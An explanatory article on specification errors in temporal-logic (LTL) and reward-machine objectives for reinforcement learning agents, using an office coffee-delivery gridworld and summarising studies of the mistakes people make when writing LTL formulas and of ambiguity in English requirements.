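# Specification error in hand-written temporal-logic and automaton objectives

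## What is a temporal-logic or automaton objective, and where can it be wrong?

A temporal-logic or automaton objective is a formal description of a learning agent's task. The designer writes down which behaviours count as correct, rather than leaving the agent to infer the task from examples or ratings. The description is either a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", or a small finite-state machine that tracks the agent's progress and gives it reward.

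The best-known of these logics is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, later adopted it. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for such agents, describes LTL as an increasingly common way to specify tasks when one agent must learn many.

Formulas are attractive partly because they have exact meanings, but an exact formula can still be wrong. A specification error is a difference between what the specification accepts or rewards and what its author meant. An agent that learns well will pursue the wrong part of the specification as effectively as the rest.

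### Why some tasks need memory

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition, not on what came before it.

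In many ordinary tasks, the reward should depend on earlier events as well as the current state. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. The state at delivery can be the same whether or not anyone asked, so standard methods for solving MDPs, which require reward to be a function of the current state, don't work. They can be used if the state is enlarged to include a record of the relevant history. Doing this by hand takes ingenuity, so Bacchus and colleagues wrote an algorithm that builds the enlarged state automatically from temporal-logic formulas.

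The running example is a similar errand in an office gridworld that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) used to introduce reward machines. A robot moves one square at a time. It picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee square, delivers it by stepping on the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The task is to fetch coffee, then reach the office, and never break a decoration.

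Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, follow a short run on a 12 × 9 version of the grid. The robot starts at (4,6), steps left onto the coffee square, steps back to (4,6), then walks down two squares to the office. Walking down from (4,6) earns a reward of 1 on this second visit but would have earned nothing on the first, so the reward can't be a function of the robot's position alone.

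Memory can matter even when the task sounds like plain avoidance. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) describe a small MDP in which the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal without entering a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal, so its probability of success is zero. With probability p, the other action enters a bad state and stays there forever; otherwise it reaches the goal without entering one. The second action is therefore the right choice for any p below 1.

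Now try to get that choice out of an ordinary reward function, with +1 for the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and γ = 0.8. Working through the discounted sums, the agent prefers the risky action only when

r (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. With p = 0.3, the bracket is negative and no positive penalty works, however large, because raising r makes the risk of an endless stay in a bad state outweigh the certainty of one brief visit. A negative penalty would technically work, but it would reward the robot for bumping into things. Adding one bit of memory that records whether a bad state has already occurred fixes the problem, because the penalty can then be applied only once.

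### Propositions, traces and formulas

A temporal-logic formula is built from atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about one moment, such as *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*. A labelling function L connects them to the environment by assigning to each state s the set L(s) of propositions true there. On the grid square with coffee, L(s) = {coffee}, and on bare floor, L(s) = ∅. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, points out that a specification can refer to events in the environment only through these labels. A formula therefore cannot forbid spilling coffee unless some label records the spill.

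A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, a sequence of sets of propositions. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace. It combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators, whose meaning at position i of an infinite trace is as follows:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at position i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
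- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A plain proposition holds at position i if it belongs to the set at that position, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. F and G include the current position.

The office task then becomes

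F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "F office" holds whenever the robot is in the office now or will be later. "coffee ∧ F office" holds when the robot is at the coffee machine and is in the office then or later. The outer F requires that such a moment occurs. The last part requires that the robot is never on a decoration. The nesting enforces the order, since F coffee ∧ F office would also accept a robot that visits the office first and the coffee machine afterwards. Littman and colleagues list F(p ∧ F q) as a standard pattern for doing two things in sequence and G ¬q as one for avoidance.

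*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) adds a "next" operator to the formula for the errand, writing F(coffee ∧ X F office) instead of F(coffee ∧ F office). In the gridworld this changes nothing, because no square carries two labels. The formulas would differ if the coffee machine were inside the office. A robot at the machine would then satisfy the version without X immediately, while the version with X would also require it to be in the office at some later step.

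All of this assumes an infinite trace, but training episodes are finite. Some formulas change meaning in LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces.

A designer can turn a formula into an objective by asking for the policy that maximises the probability of producing a trace that satisfies it. Bacchiani describes looser arrangements, in which some pipelines derive a reward from the formula and others use it only as a monitor, with no effect on the reward.

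### The same task as a machine

Progression is a mechanical way to turn the formula into an automaton. After each label, it rewrites the formula to describe what the robot still has to do. Zheng and colleagues use it to build their machines.

For the office task it goes like this. Bare floor leaves the formula unchanged. Once the robot reads {coffee}, what remains is F office ∧ G ¬decoration. Once it then reads {office}, what remains is G ¬decoration. A {decoration} label at any point turns the whole thing into "false", and nothing afterwards can rescue it. No label in the grid leads to any other formula, so the automaton has four states:

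- **Start**, where the robot owes the full task. Coffee leads to Carrying, a decoration leads to Failed, and anything else leaves the machine where it is. Visiting the office at this stage does nothing.
- **Carrying**, where the robot owes a visit to the office. The office leads to Delivered and a decoration to Failed.
- **Delivered**, where the robot owes only continued care. A decoration still leads to Failed.
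- **Failed**, which has no way out.

The automaton accepts an infinite trace if the run reaches Delivered and stays there forever. The first trace below is the run from Parac and colleagues. In the second, the robot clips a vase on the way.

| Step | First trace | State after reading | Second trace | State after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | Start | ∅ | Start |
| 1 | {coffee} | Carrying | {coffee} | Carrying |
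| 2 | ∅ | Carrying | {decoration} | Failed |
| 3 | ∅ | Carrying | ∅ | Failed |
| 4 | {office} | Delivered | {office} | Failed |

If both robots stand on bare floor from then on, the automaton accepts the first trace and rejects the second, even though the second robot brought the coffee.

A reward machine is this kind of automaton with a reward attached to each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple version as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and T is a set of terminal states that end the run. (They call this set F, but F here stands for "eventually".) The function δᵤ maps the current machine state and label to the next machine state, and δᵣ maps them to a numerical reward. For the coffee errand, the step from Carrying to Delivered gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0.

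The agent chooses its actions based on the pair (s, u), where s is its position and u is the machine state. The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so ordinary learning algorithms work. For example, the agent can learn one value for the square (4,6) when the machine is in Start and another when the machine is in Carrying.

In the example, the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues draw gives the robot its reward and ends the episode at delivery, whereas G ¬decoration in the formula applies forever. A robot that delivers the coffee and then reverses into a vase therefore violates the formula but still gets full reward from the machine. This makes no difference if the robot switches off at delivery, but if it keeps working in the office, the formula and the machine are different specifications of what sounds like one task. Hand-written machines also go wrong in ways that formulas can't,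 because someone has to choose every reward and every transition.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives and proved that LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. An LTL objective ranks policies only by their probability of satisfying the formula, whereas a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted reward.

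### What is exact, and what is not

A trace either satisfies a formula or does not, so each formula defines a precise set of accepted traces, A. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training agents on many LTL tasks, relies on an earlier result that an algorithm can turn any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces in A.

The author also has in mind a set of traces, I, that they would be happy with. The mathematics above does not refer to I. There is a specification error whenever A and I differ, which can happen in two ways. A can include traces outside I, so behaviour that the author would object to satisfies the objective. For example, F sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers the coffee after three weeks satisfies the office formula. A can also leave out traces in I, which are good behaviour that the agent then has no reason to learn.

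Better training brings the agent closer to A but does not bring A closer to I. Once the objective has a precise meaning and the learner is good at achieving it, most of the remaining risk is that somebody wrote the wrong specification. The total risk might still be lower than with a vague objective.

Software verification has the same problem. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, summarizes how far the results depend on the specification as "garbage in, garbage out". She describes a study of an automated air traffic control design in which preparing the inputs (the formulas and a model of the system) took over 100 person-hours, while the automated checking took under 10 hours of computer time. A larger follow-up needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks averaging about five minutes each.

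In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to shift more of the difficulty in verification from proofs to specifications. The correctness proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. If AI can produce such proofs with little human effort, he argues, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. This doesn't worry him much, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

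Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what was meant. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize the two as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) ties validation to user expectations and the product's intended purpose, and NASA's software handbook describes it as making sure that people have defined the right behaviours. Usage varies, though. Barry Boehm's 1984 definition, quoted in the Irvine slides, describes validation as checking finished software against its requirements, which would not reveal that a requirement was wrong.

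For the office robot, verification means calculating or estimating how often the trained policy satisfies the formula. A perfect score is no evidence about the three-week delivery. It can mislead even as a measure of whether the policy satisfies the formula, because a formula can hold vacuously, for example when the situation it was written for never comes up.

### Five places where error enters

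When a robot is rewarded for getting a person coffee, a mistake can occur in five places: the author's intent, the English requirement, the formula or automaton, the labelling function, and the assumptions about the environment.

The intent behind a specification can itself be incomplete. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025), which covers the control software of a real canal lock, gives an example. During modelling, the question arose of whether the traffic lights for ships may turn green in emergency mode. The experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. The specification eventually allowed it because an earlier model had, although the paper remarks that this felt unnatural. In the terms used above, the set I did not settle whether this behaviour was intended, but the specification had to either allow or forbid it.

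Requirements for physical systems usually start out in ordinary language, and a person then translates them into a formal specification by hand. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that this step takes real skill in formal methods, and that language models can help but need careful human supervision because they make errors. The English may already be ambiguous before anyone translates it. For example, "bring coffee to the office" leaves open whether one trip is enough, and "never hit a decoration" leaves open whether brushing against one counts.

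The formal text can also contain plain mistakes. By its writers' own account, the lock specification had a fair share of them, some conceptual and some just typing or copy-and-paste errors. Its description of the software's behaviour runs to 374 lines, and one of the formulas used to check that description takes more than 200 lines by itself. The office formula fits on one line, so it makes writing a correct specification look easier than it can be.

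A correct formula can still receive wrong labels. Parac and colleagues call the usual assumption of a perfect labelling function a "key limitation", since real sensors and AI classifiers are rarely perfect. The harm from a wrong label depends on the task. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a sensor that reports coffee on a square that contains water. A reward machine can still give the right reward if the task is to bring coffee or water to the office, but if the task is to bring coffee, the robot can deliver water and produce a trace that satisfies the objective.

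Even with flawless sensors, someone has to decide what *coffee* means. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the world. Every atomic proposition depends on a designation, so the meaning of a formula depends on ordinary language. In the gridworld, *coffee* means "the robot is on the coffee square", which is the same as having coffee only if the machine works and nobody takes the coffee on the way.

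That last condition is an assumption about the environment. Zave even says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing" that matters. The office formula relies on two unstated assumptions, that the coffee machine has coffee in it and that a clear path to the office exists. Without a clear path, no policy can satisfy the formula. If the machine is empty, the robot can still satisfy the formula by stepping on the coffee square and walking to the office, but it delivers no coffee.

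Smaller assumptions can be just as damaging. Littman and colleagues give an example with the formula G g, "stay in the good state forever", and two actions that each keep the agent there with some probability per step. The formula is certain to hold if that probability is 1, but at 0.999999 the agent eventually leaves, so the chance of satisfying the formula is zero. No finite number of trials is guaranteed to distinguish the two cases.

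The same thing can happen to G ¬decoration. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that every policy has at least a small fixed chance of hitting a decoration at each step. Over an infinite run, every policy then satisfies the formula with probability zero, so the objective ranks a careful robot no higher than one that drives straight through the decorations.

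## What mistakes do people make when they write a formula?

Translating an English requirement into a formula is probably the easiest to study of the five steps where error enters. A researcher can give people a sentence, ask for a formula, and use software to check whether it accepts the same traces as the correct formula.

A roboticist's talk on planning with LTL prompted the first detailed study of this kind. Two computer scientists from Brown University attended. The speaker began with a short tutorial on the logic that contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although the audience knew some LTL. The two wondered how common such mistakes were, even among people trained in formal methods. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) does not describe the mistake, but it reports the two years of tests that followed.

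### Four rounds of tests

The first round, in spring 2020, involved 90 students on an applied logic course. Experts tend to overlook difficulties that they no longer have, so the researchers used software that lets students write questions for each other and favours the questions that produce disagreement. The students wrote 177 questions and gave 1,787 answers. From the wrong answers the researchers drew up 15 suspected misconceptions, which they then tested on new people:

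- In spring 2021, 57 students from the next year's course answered 19 questions each about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.
- In summer 2021, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL answered nine questions each, drawn at random from the same pool. Of these, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods.
- In spring 2022, 11 students answered 19 questions about a toy locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud on a video call.

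Some questions gave a formula and a trace and asked whether the trace satisfies the formula. Others gave a formula and asked for an English translation, and the rest gave an English sentence and asked for a formula.

A wrong answer can come from a careless slip or from a misunderstanding of the logic, and the researchers were mainly interested in misunderstandings. Two of them sorted the wrong answers using a code book of eleven labels, developed over eight practice sessions. In a final test on 28 formulas, they agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The students who talked aloud in 2022 gave more direct evidence of what people were thinking.

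The shares of wrong translations were:

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made mistakes about twice as often when writing a formula as when describing one in words. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Someone who translates red U green as "red is on until green is on" has copied the formula word for word, so a marker can't tell what they think "until" means. A written formula shows its writer's understanding more clearly. The figure for researchers is also based on only 58 formulas, two from each person.

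In the examples below, the last set shown in each trace repeats forever.

### A missing "always"

The most common writing error was leaving out a G. This error appeared in 47 formulas from the 2021 students, 7 from the researchers and 10 from the 2022 students. In every round, each sentence in the test had at least one answer with this error.

One sentence described a blinking red light: if the light is on at any step, it must be off one step later and back on two steps later. The intended formula is

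G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)),

where → means "if … then" and counts as true at any moment when its left side is false. A typical wrong answer was

red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red).

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. If the light is off at that moment, the formula is true whatever the light does afterwards. The trace ∅, {red}, {red}, … satisfies the written formula but violates the intended one. The same omission in the office task would turn G ¬decoration into ¬decoration, which only requires that the robot not start on a vase.

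English makes it easy to leave out the G. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, looked for linguistic causes of the wrong formulas from the researchers and the 2022 students. His example is "The door will open when you approach", which can describe a single occasion or a standing rule. LTL needs a G to express the rule. By Gordon's count, this and a few related features of English could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. He classified the mistakes alone, using only the written answers, so some of them may have been slips.

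People also assume the missing G when they read a formula. Four researchers and four of the 2022 students read red → X X X red as a rule that applies at all times, but it constrains the light only if the light is on at the start. A reviewer who makes the same assumption as the writer could therefore approve a formula that lacks the G.

### A condition at the wrong moment

Some people write ∧ when they mean "and then". In another of Gordon's examples, "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset", readers assume the ride came second, although the word "and" doesn't require that order. In LTL, ∧ never implies an order, but two of the 2021 students and two researchers wrote x ∧ y where they needed x ∧ X y.

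Someone who wants the office robot to reach coffee, and the office one step later, might write F(coffee ∧ office) instead of F(coffee ∧ X office). The trace {coffee}, {office}, ∅, … satisfies the second formula but violates the first. No square on the office grid has both labels, so no robot could satisfy the first formula.

The same mistake occurs with →, and there it can be harder to see. One student in 2022 needed to express, as part of a longer answer, that once the red light has been on it stays off. The intended formula is G(red → X G ¬red), and the student wrote

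G(red → G ¬red).

If red is on at step i, the right-hand side applies from step i itself, so red must also be off at step i, a contradiction. The formula therefore reduces to G ¬red, which means the light can never come on. The trace {red}, ∅, … satisfies the intended formula but not this one. The other half of the student's answer required red to come on at some point, so no trace satisfies the whole answer.

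Greenman and colleagues suggest that language designers could help by adding a version of "and" whose right-hand side starts one step later. PSL, a hardware specification language, already has a version of "if … then" that works this way.

### One operator too many

Other people put in an operator that doesn't belong. The researchers labelled 22 formulas from the 2021 students as misusing G, F or U, and most of these had an extra operator. A common one was

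G(red) U ¬red.

The formula looks fine if you read it as "red is always on until it isn't." That is usually written red U ¬red. The extra G greatly changes the meaning, as the definition of "until" in the first section shows.

For the formula to hold at step 0, there must be some step j ≥ 0 where red is off, and G red must hold at every step before j. Suppose j is 1 or more. Then G red must hold at step 0, which means that red is on at every step from 0 onwards, including step j. But red is off at step j, so this is impossible. The only remaining choice is j = 0. There are no steps before step 0, so the requirement about earlier steps has nothing to apply to, and all that remains is that red is off at step 0. Hence

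G(red) U ¬red is equivalent to ¬red.

Greenman and colleagues call this formula, (G red) U ¬red, unsatisfiable, but under the standard semantics given in their own appendix, any trace that begins with red off satisfies it. Moving the brackets to get G(red U ¬red) doesn't make it unsatisfiable either, since that only requires red to be off infinitely often. They are right that the formula is wrong, because the trace {red}, ∅, … satisfies red U ¬red but violates the version with the extra G.

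The correction matters if somebody uses the formula to train an agent. With an unsatisfiable formula, every policy scores zero from every starting state, so the designer is likely to suspect the formula. With this one, every policy gets full marks if the light is off at the start and zero if it is on. A designer who always starts with the light off would therefore see a perfect score, even though the agent's actions make no difference.

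The extra G isn't always so destructive. By the same reasoning, G(x) U y holds when y is true at the start, or when x is always true and y eventually happens. Suppose a designer wants the office robot to avoid decorations until it reaches the office. The formula ¬decoration U office accepts the trace ∅, {office}, {decoration}, ∅, …, in which the robot breaks a vase after arriving, but (G ¬decoration) U office rejects it. Some designers would prefer the second result, even though they hadn't meant to specify it.

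### "Eventually" does not mean the first time

F φ is true if φ holds at some moment, but several people read F as picking out the first suitable moment. For example, F G red requires red to eventually come on and stay on. The trace {red}, ∅, {red}, … satisfies it because red stays on from the third state onward. Four of the students who judged such traces said that the permanent stretch had to start at the first red state.

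People who believe that F ("eventually") rules out earlier occurrences write formulas that are too weak. Several people, including researchers, got the formula for "exactly once" wrong in this way. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and had also come across it in robotics talks.

Some students also wrongly assumed that a light keeps its current setting until the formula mentions it again. In LTL, the light can change at any step where the formula doesn't constrain it.

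### Two misreadings of "until"

The formula red U blue requires blue to come on eventually. A weaker operator, usually written W, drops this requirement. The formula x W y holds if x U y holds or if x is true forever. A trace in which red stays on forever and blue never comes on therefore satisfies red W blue but violates red U blue. Half of the 2021 students, 9 of the 11 students in 2022 and two of the researchers treated U as if it were W.

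Suppose the office robot must stay out of the office until it has coffee, but nobody has asked for coffee yet. The designer intends ¬office W coffee but writes ¬office U coffee. A robot that waits in the corridor forever produces the trace ∅, ∅, …, which satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Training on the second would push the robot to fetch coffee that nobody asked for.

Someone who mistakenly believes that U is weak can still write a correct formula. They may write (x U y) ∧ F y to make sure that y happens. The F y is redundant, so the formula accepts exactly the same traces as x U y and software marks it as correct. The error rates therefore leave out some people who misunderstand the logic and will get a different sentence wrong.

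The second misreading is that x must stop when y begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. The formula motor U destination does not require the motor to switch off on arrival, though most people would expect it to. It accepts the trace {motor}, {motor, destination}, …, where the robot arrives and the motor runs forever. The formula motor U (¬motor ∧ destination) rejects that trace but still allows the motor to start again one step after arrival.

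In the 2022 study, this misreading appeared when people described formulas or judged traces, but the researchers found no written formula that clearly came from it. This is only weak evidence that people avoid the mistake when writing formulas, since the study's sentences may not have given them an opportunity to make it.

### X taken to cover several steps

X X X red means that red is on exactly three steps from now. Some beginners think that it covers the whole interval, so that red is on for three steps. Asked for a formula for "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", they wrote

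G ¬X X X red

when they should have written G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red).

The written formula requires red to be off three steps after every step, so the light must be off from step 3 onwards but is unconstrained at steps 0, 1 and 2. Each formula allows traces that the other rules out. A light that starts on and then alternates between off and on never has three red states in a row, but it violates the written formula at step 4. The trace {red}, {red}, {red}, ∅, … satisfies the written formula even though it has three red states in a row, which the sentence forbids.

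The researchers suspected this misconception after the first round, but it hardly appeared in the next three, so they set it aside until it reappeared when they tested students new to LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports eleven wrong answers like the one above, eight of them from students who had read a textbook chapter but had not yet had a lecture on the subject. None of the more experienced groups made the mistake in that study, so practice may correct it quickly.

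The operator's name also caused mistakes. The 2021 students used Electrum, a tool in which X is written "after", and some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English. Electrum didn't report an error because it inserted an "and" between adjacent terms. One student's attempt at the blinking-light sentence thus became a formula that required red to be both on and off at once. The researchers later taught the operator as "next_state", and the maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line.

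### Errors among specialists

The 2024 study collected more than 3,000 answers from five surveys. Two classes at a UK university and the attendees of a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in AI answered questions that compared LTL with LTLf. A US class on embedded systems answered questions on LTL alone, once before a lecture on it and once after. The percentages of wrong answers were:

| Group | People | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
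|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium attendees, 2023 | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students before the lecture, 2022 | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US students after the lecture, 2022 | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Writing a formula was the hardest of these tasks for every group, although the rows are only roughly comparable because the surveys contained different questions. The first three groups also had to explain why a finite trace fails a formula (20%, 4% and 22% wrong) and judge whether an equation relating two formulas still holds in LTLf (7%, 7% and 21% wrong).

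The symposium result is the most surprising. Greenman and colleagues describe the event as a gathering of world-class researchers in temporal logic, yet 32 of the 95 formulas they collected there were wrong. For "blue is on in at least two states", two of the answers were

F(blue) U F(blue).

Both sides of the formula are evaluated through to the end of the trace, and the formula is equivalent to F blue. The respondents seem to have thought that the left side applies only to the first part of the trace and the right side to the rest. The trace {blue}, ∅, … satisfies the formula with a single blue state. The correct formula is F(blue ∧ X F blue), which requires at least two.

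Two of the US students made a similar mistake when asked for a formula describing a light that is on for zero or more states and then off for good. They wrote G(green) U G(¬green) instead of green U G(¬green). Their formula reduces to G(¬green) by the argument given above for red, so the light can never come on.

Another symposium attendee wanted blue to alternate between on and off and wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue). This formula is unsatisfiable because G requires blue to be on at every step, while X ¬blue, applied at step 0, requires it to be off at step 1. The attendee apparently expected G to apply the pattern at every second step.

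The 34% deserves less weight for several reasons. Attendees had 15 minutes for the survey during the conference, and only ten of the 24 finished in that time. Six replied weeks or months later and may have been colleagues of attendees. Only eleven people in the group claimed to know LTLf. Each writing question asked for both an LTL and an LTLf formula, so one misunderstanding could count as two wrong answers. Across all the groups, for example, 24 wrong answers about "exactly once" came from 14 people. Even so, expertise didn't prevent basic errors.

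### How far the error rates carry over

None of these percentages estimates how often a working engineer writes a wrong formula. For the 2021 and 2022 tests, the researchers picked the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in the first round, so a random sample of requirements would probably have produced fewer errors per sentence.

The tests were also artificial in ways that could push the error rates up or down. People have no expectations about how a panel of coloured lights should behave, but someone writing a formula for a real robot may notice that it permits something absurd. Students still got 47% of the formulas wrong on the locomotive questions, which were slightly more concrete than the lights. The test sentences could also have made errors less likely, because they were short and had been revised several times. Real requirements are often longer and vaguer, like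 those for the canal lock in the first section.

The participants had little help from tools. The 2021 students were supposed to check only that their formulas were grammatical, although Electrum could have shown them example traces, which would probably have exposed many of the errors above. A tool that compares a system with its formula is less useful because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, it finds no counterexample if both are wrong in the same way. This is normal for a reinforcement learning agent, because training fits the agent's behaviour to the formula, including any mistakes in it.

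Before their LTLf survey, the UK students of 2023 had one lecture on LTL and took the 2022 question set as homework. They got 92% of the answers right, while the US embedded-systems students got 64% right on nearly the same set after their own lecture. The UK students may have been better prepared or more interested, since they were in their last undergraduate year or on a master's degree and had chosen a course about building agents from temporal-logic specifications. Whatever the reason, their score shows that high error rates are not inevitable with LTL.

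Even at 92% accuracy, a specification with many parts has a substantial chance of containing an error. If each of ten formulas had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong formula would be 57%. Accuracy at writing formulas is probably lower than 92%, since that figure also covers the easier tasks of describing formulas and judging traces.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent data from a free online tutor that the same team built. About 254 users answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The missing G was again the most common problem, at 29% of wrong answers. The tutor uses multiple-choice questions whose wrong options come from the earlier catalogue of errors, so its data can show that known mistakes persist but are unlikely to reveal new ones.

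The scoring depends on a judgement about what each English sentence means. Of the 2021 students' formulas that were marked wrong, 18 were correct under a reading the researchers hadn't intended. After rewording the sentences, the researchers found only one more such answer.

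## When does one requirement allow several formulas?

Before marking a formula as wrong, someone has to decide what the English sentence means, and many sentences have more than one reasonable meaning. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step as the request, exactly one step later, or at any later step:

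G(request → grant)

G(request → X grant)

G(request → X F grant)

A distinguishing trace satisfies one candidate formula and violates another. For example, {request, grant}, ∅, … satisfies only the same-step formula, and {request}, ∅, {grant}, ∅, … satisfies only the any-later-step formula.

All three formulas are defensible. The formula request → grant, with no G, would be wrong because it ignores the word "every". An ambiguous sentence leads to a specification error when the formula expresses one reading and the author meant another. Such errors are hard to catch because a reviewer who compares the formula with the sentence will find a fair translation.

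Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, list four plausible formulas for the phrase "signal READY holds", in which the signal is on now, on in the next step, always on, or unchanged for one step. Each ambiguous phrase also multiplies the number of possible translations, so a requirements document with ten phrases that each have two readings has 1,024.

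People often don't notice that they have chosen one reading of a requirement. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 436 English requirements for robots, and two of them independently matched each one to a catalogue of ready-made formulas. The catalogue couldn't express 66 of the requirements, and at least one of the two flagged another 102 as ambiguous. Both thought the remaining 268 were clear, yet they chose different formulas for 156 of them (58%). Some of the 156 may be slips, or two ways of writing the same thing, so 58% is an upper limit on the ambiguity that neither noticed, though it is still high for people who had designed the catalogue.

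### A state or a change

Suppose the office robot must beep when its warning light turns on. If the requirement is about the light being on, the robot must beep at every step while it is on:

G(light → beep).

If it is about the change from off to on, one beep is enough:

G((¬light ∧ X light) → X beep).

The trace ∅, {light, beep}, {light}, ∅, … satisfies the second formula but not the first.

"Turns on" suggests a change, but engineers often write "when", which can refer to a change or to a continuing state. Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, takes an example from a set of Lockheed Martin test problems, in which an autopilot must switch to standby "when the pilot is in control". He asks whether the requirement applies at every moment the pilot is in control or only at the moment the pilot takes over.

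The change reading leaves open whether the robot must beep if the light is already on at the start. The formula above doesn't require it to. FRET, the NASA tool that the tutorial describes, treats a condition that holds at the start as if it had just become true, so the robot would have to beep. The trace {light}, ∅, … therefore satisfies the formula above but violates FRET's reading.

### "Until" when the event never comes

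The previous section described people who read the operator U as the weaker W. The English word "until" is itself ambiguous. "Stay out of the office until you have coffee" doesn't specify whether the robot must ever get coffee, so U and W are both defensible translations.

Two published catalogues of formulas make opposite choices here. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, have a template called Precedence, which for coffee before office gives

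F office → (¬office U (coffee ∧ ¬office)).

The nearest template from Menghi and colleagues, Past Avoidance, gives

¬office U coffee.

A robot that never moves produces the trace ∅, ∅, …, which satisfies the Precedence formula but violates the Past Avoidance formula. Switching from the older catalogue to the newer one could therefore turn a restriction on the robot into a task it must complete.

A strong "until" has larger effects inside a G. Bögli, Rohani and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements*, translated requirements from SpaceWire, a standard for data links on board spacecraft. One of them forbids a device to send data until it has received at least one flow-control token, by which the device at the other end signals that it has room. With shortened names, their formula is

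G(¬send U token).

G(p U q) is equivalent to G(p ∨ q) ∧ G F q. Both formulas require p to be true at every step where q is false, and q to be true infinitely often.

The effect on the device depends on when the proposition *token* is true. If it becomes true when the first token arrives and stays true, the formula adds to the English only the requirement that a token must eventually arrive. That is already awkward, because the other device sends the tokens, and its silence would count as a violation. If *token* is true only at the moment of arrival, the device may send data only at those moments, and tokens must keep arriving forever. Under this meaning of *token*, the trace {token}, {send}, ∅, … fits the English but violates the formula. It satisfies ¬send W token.

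### Where "after" and "before" begin and end

"After the alarm sounds, the robot stays out of the office" could mean either of these:

G(alarm → G ¬office)

G(alarm → X G ¬office)

The two versions differ when the robot is in the office as the alarm sounds and leaves at once, as in the trace {alarm, office}, ∅, …. The version without X rejects this trace. Omitting X was clearly an error for the red light in the previous section, but a robot can be in the office when an alarm sounds, so both versions make sense here.

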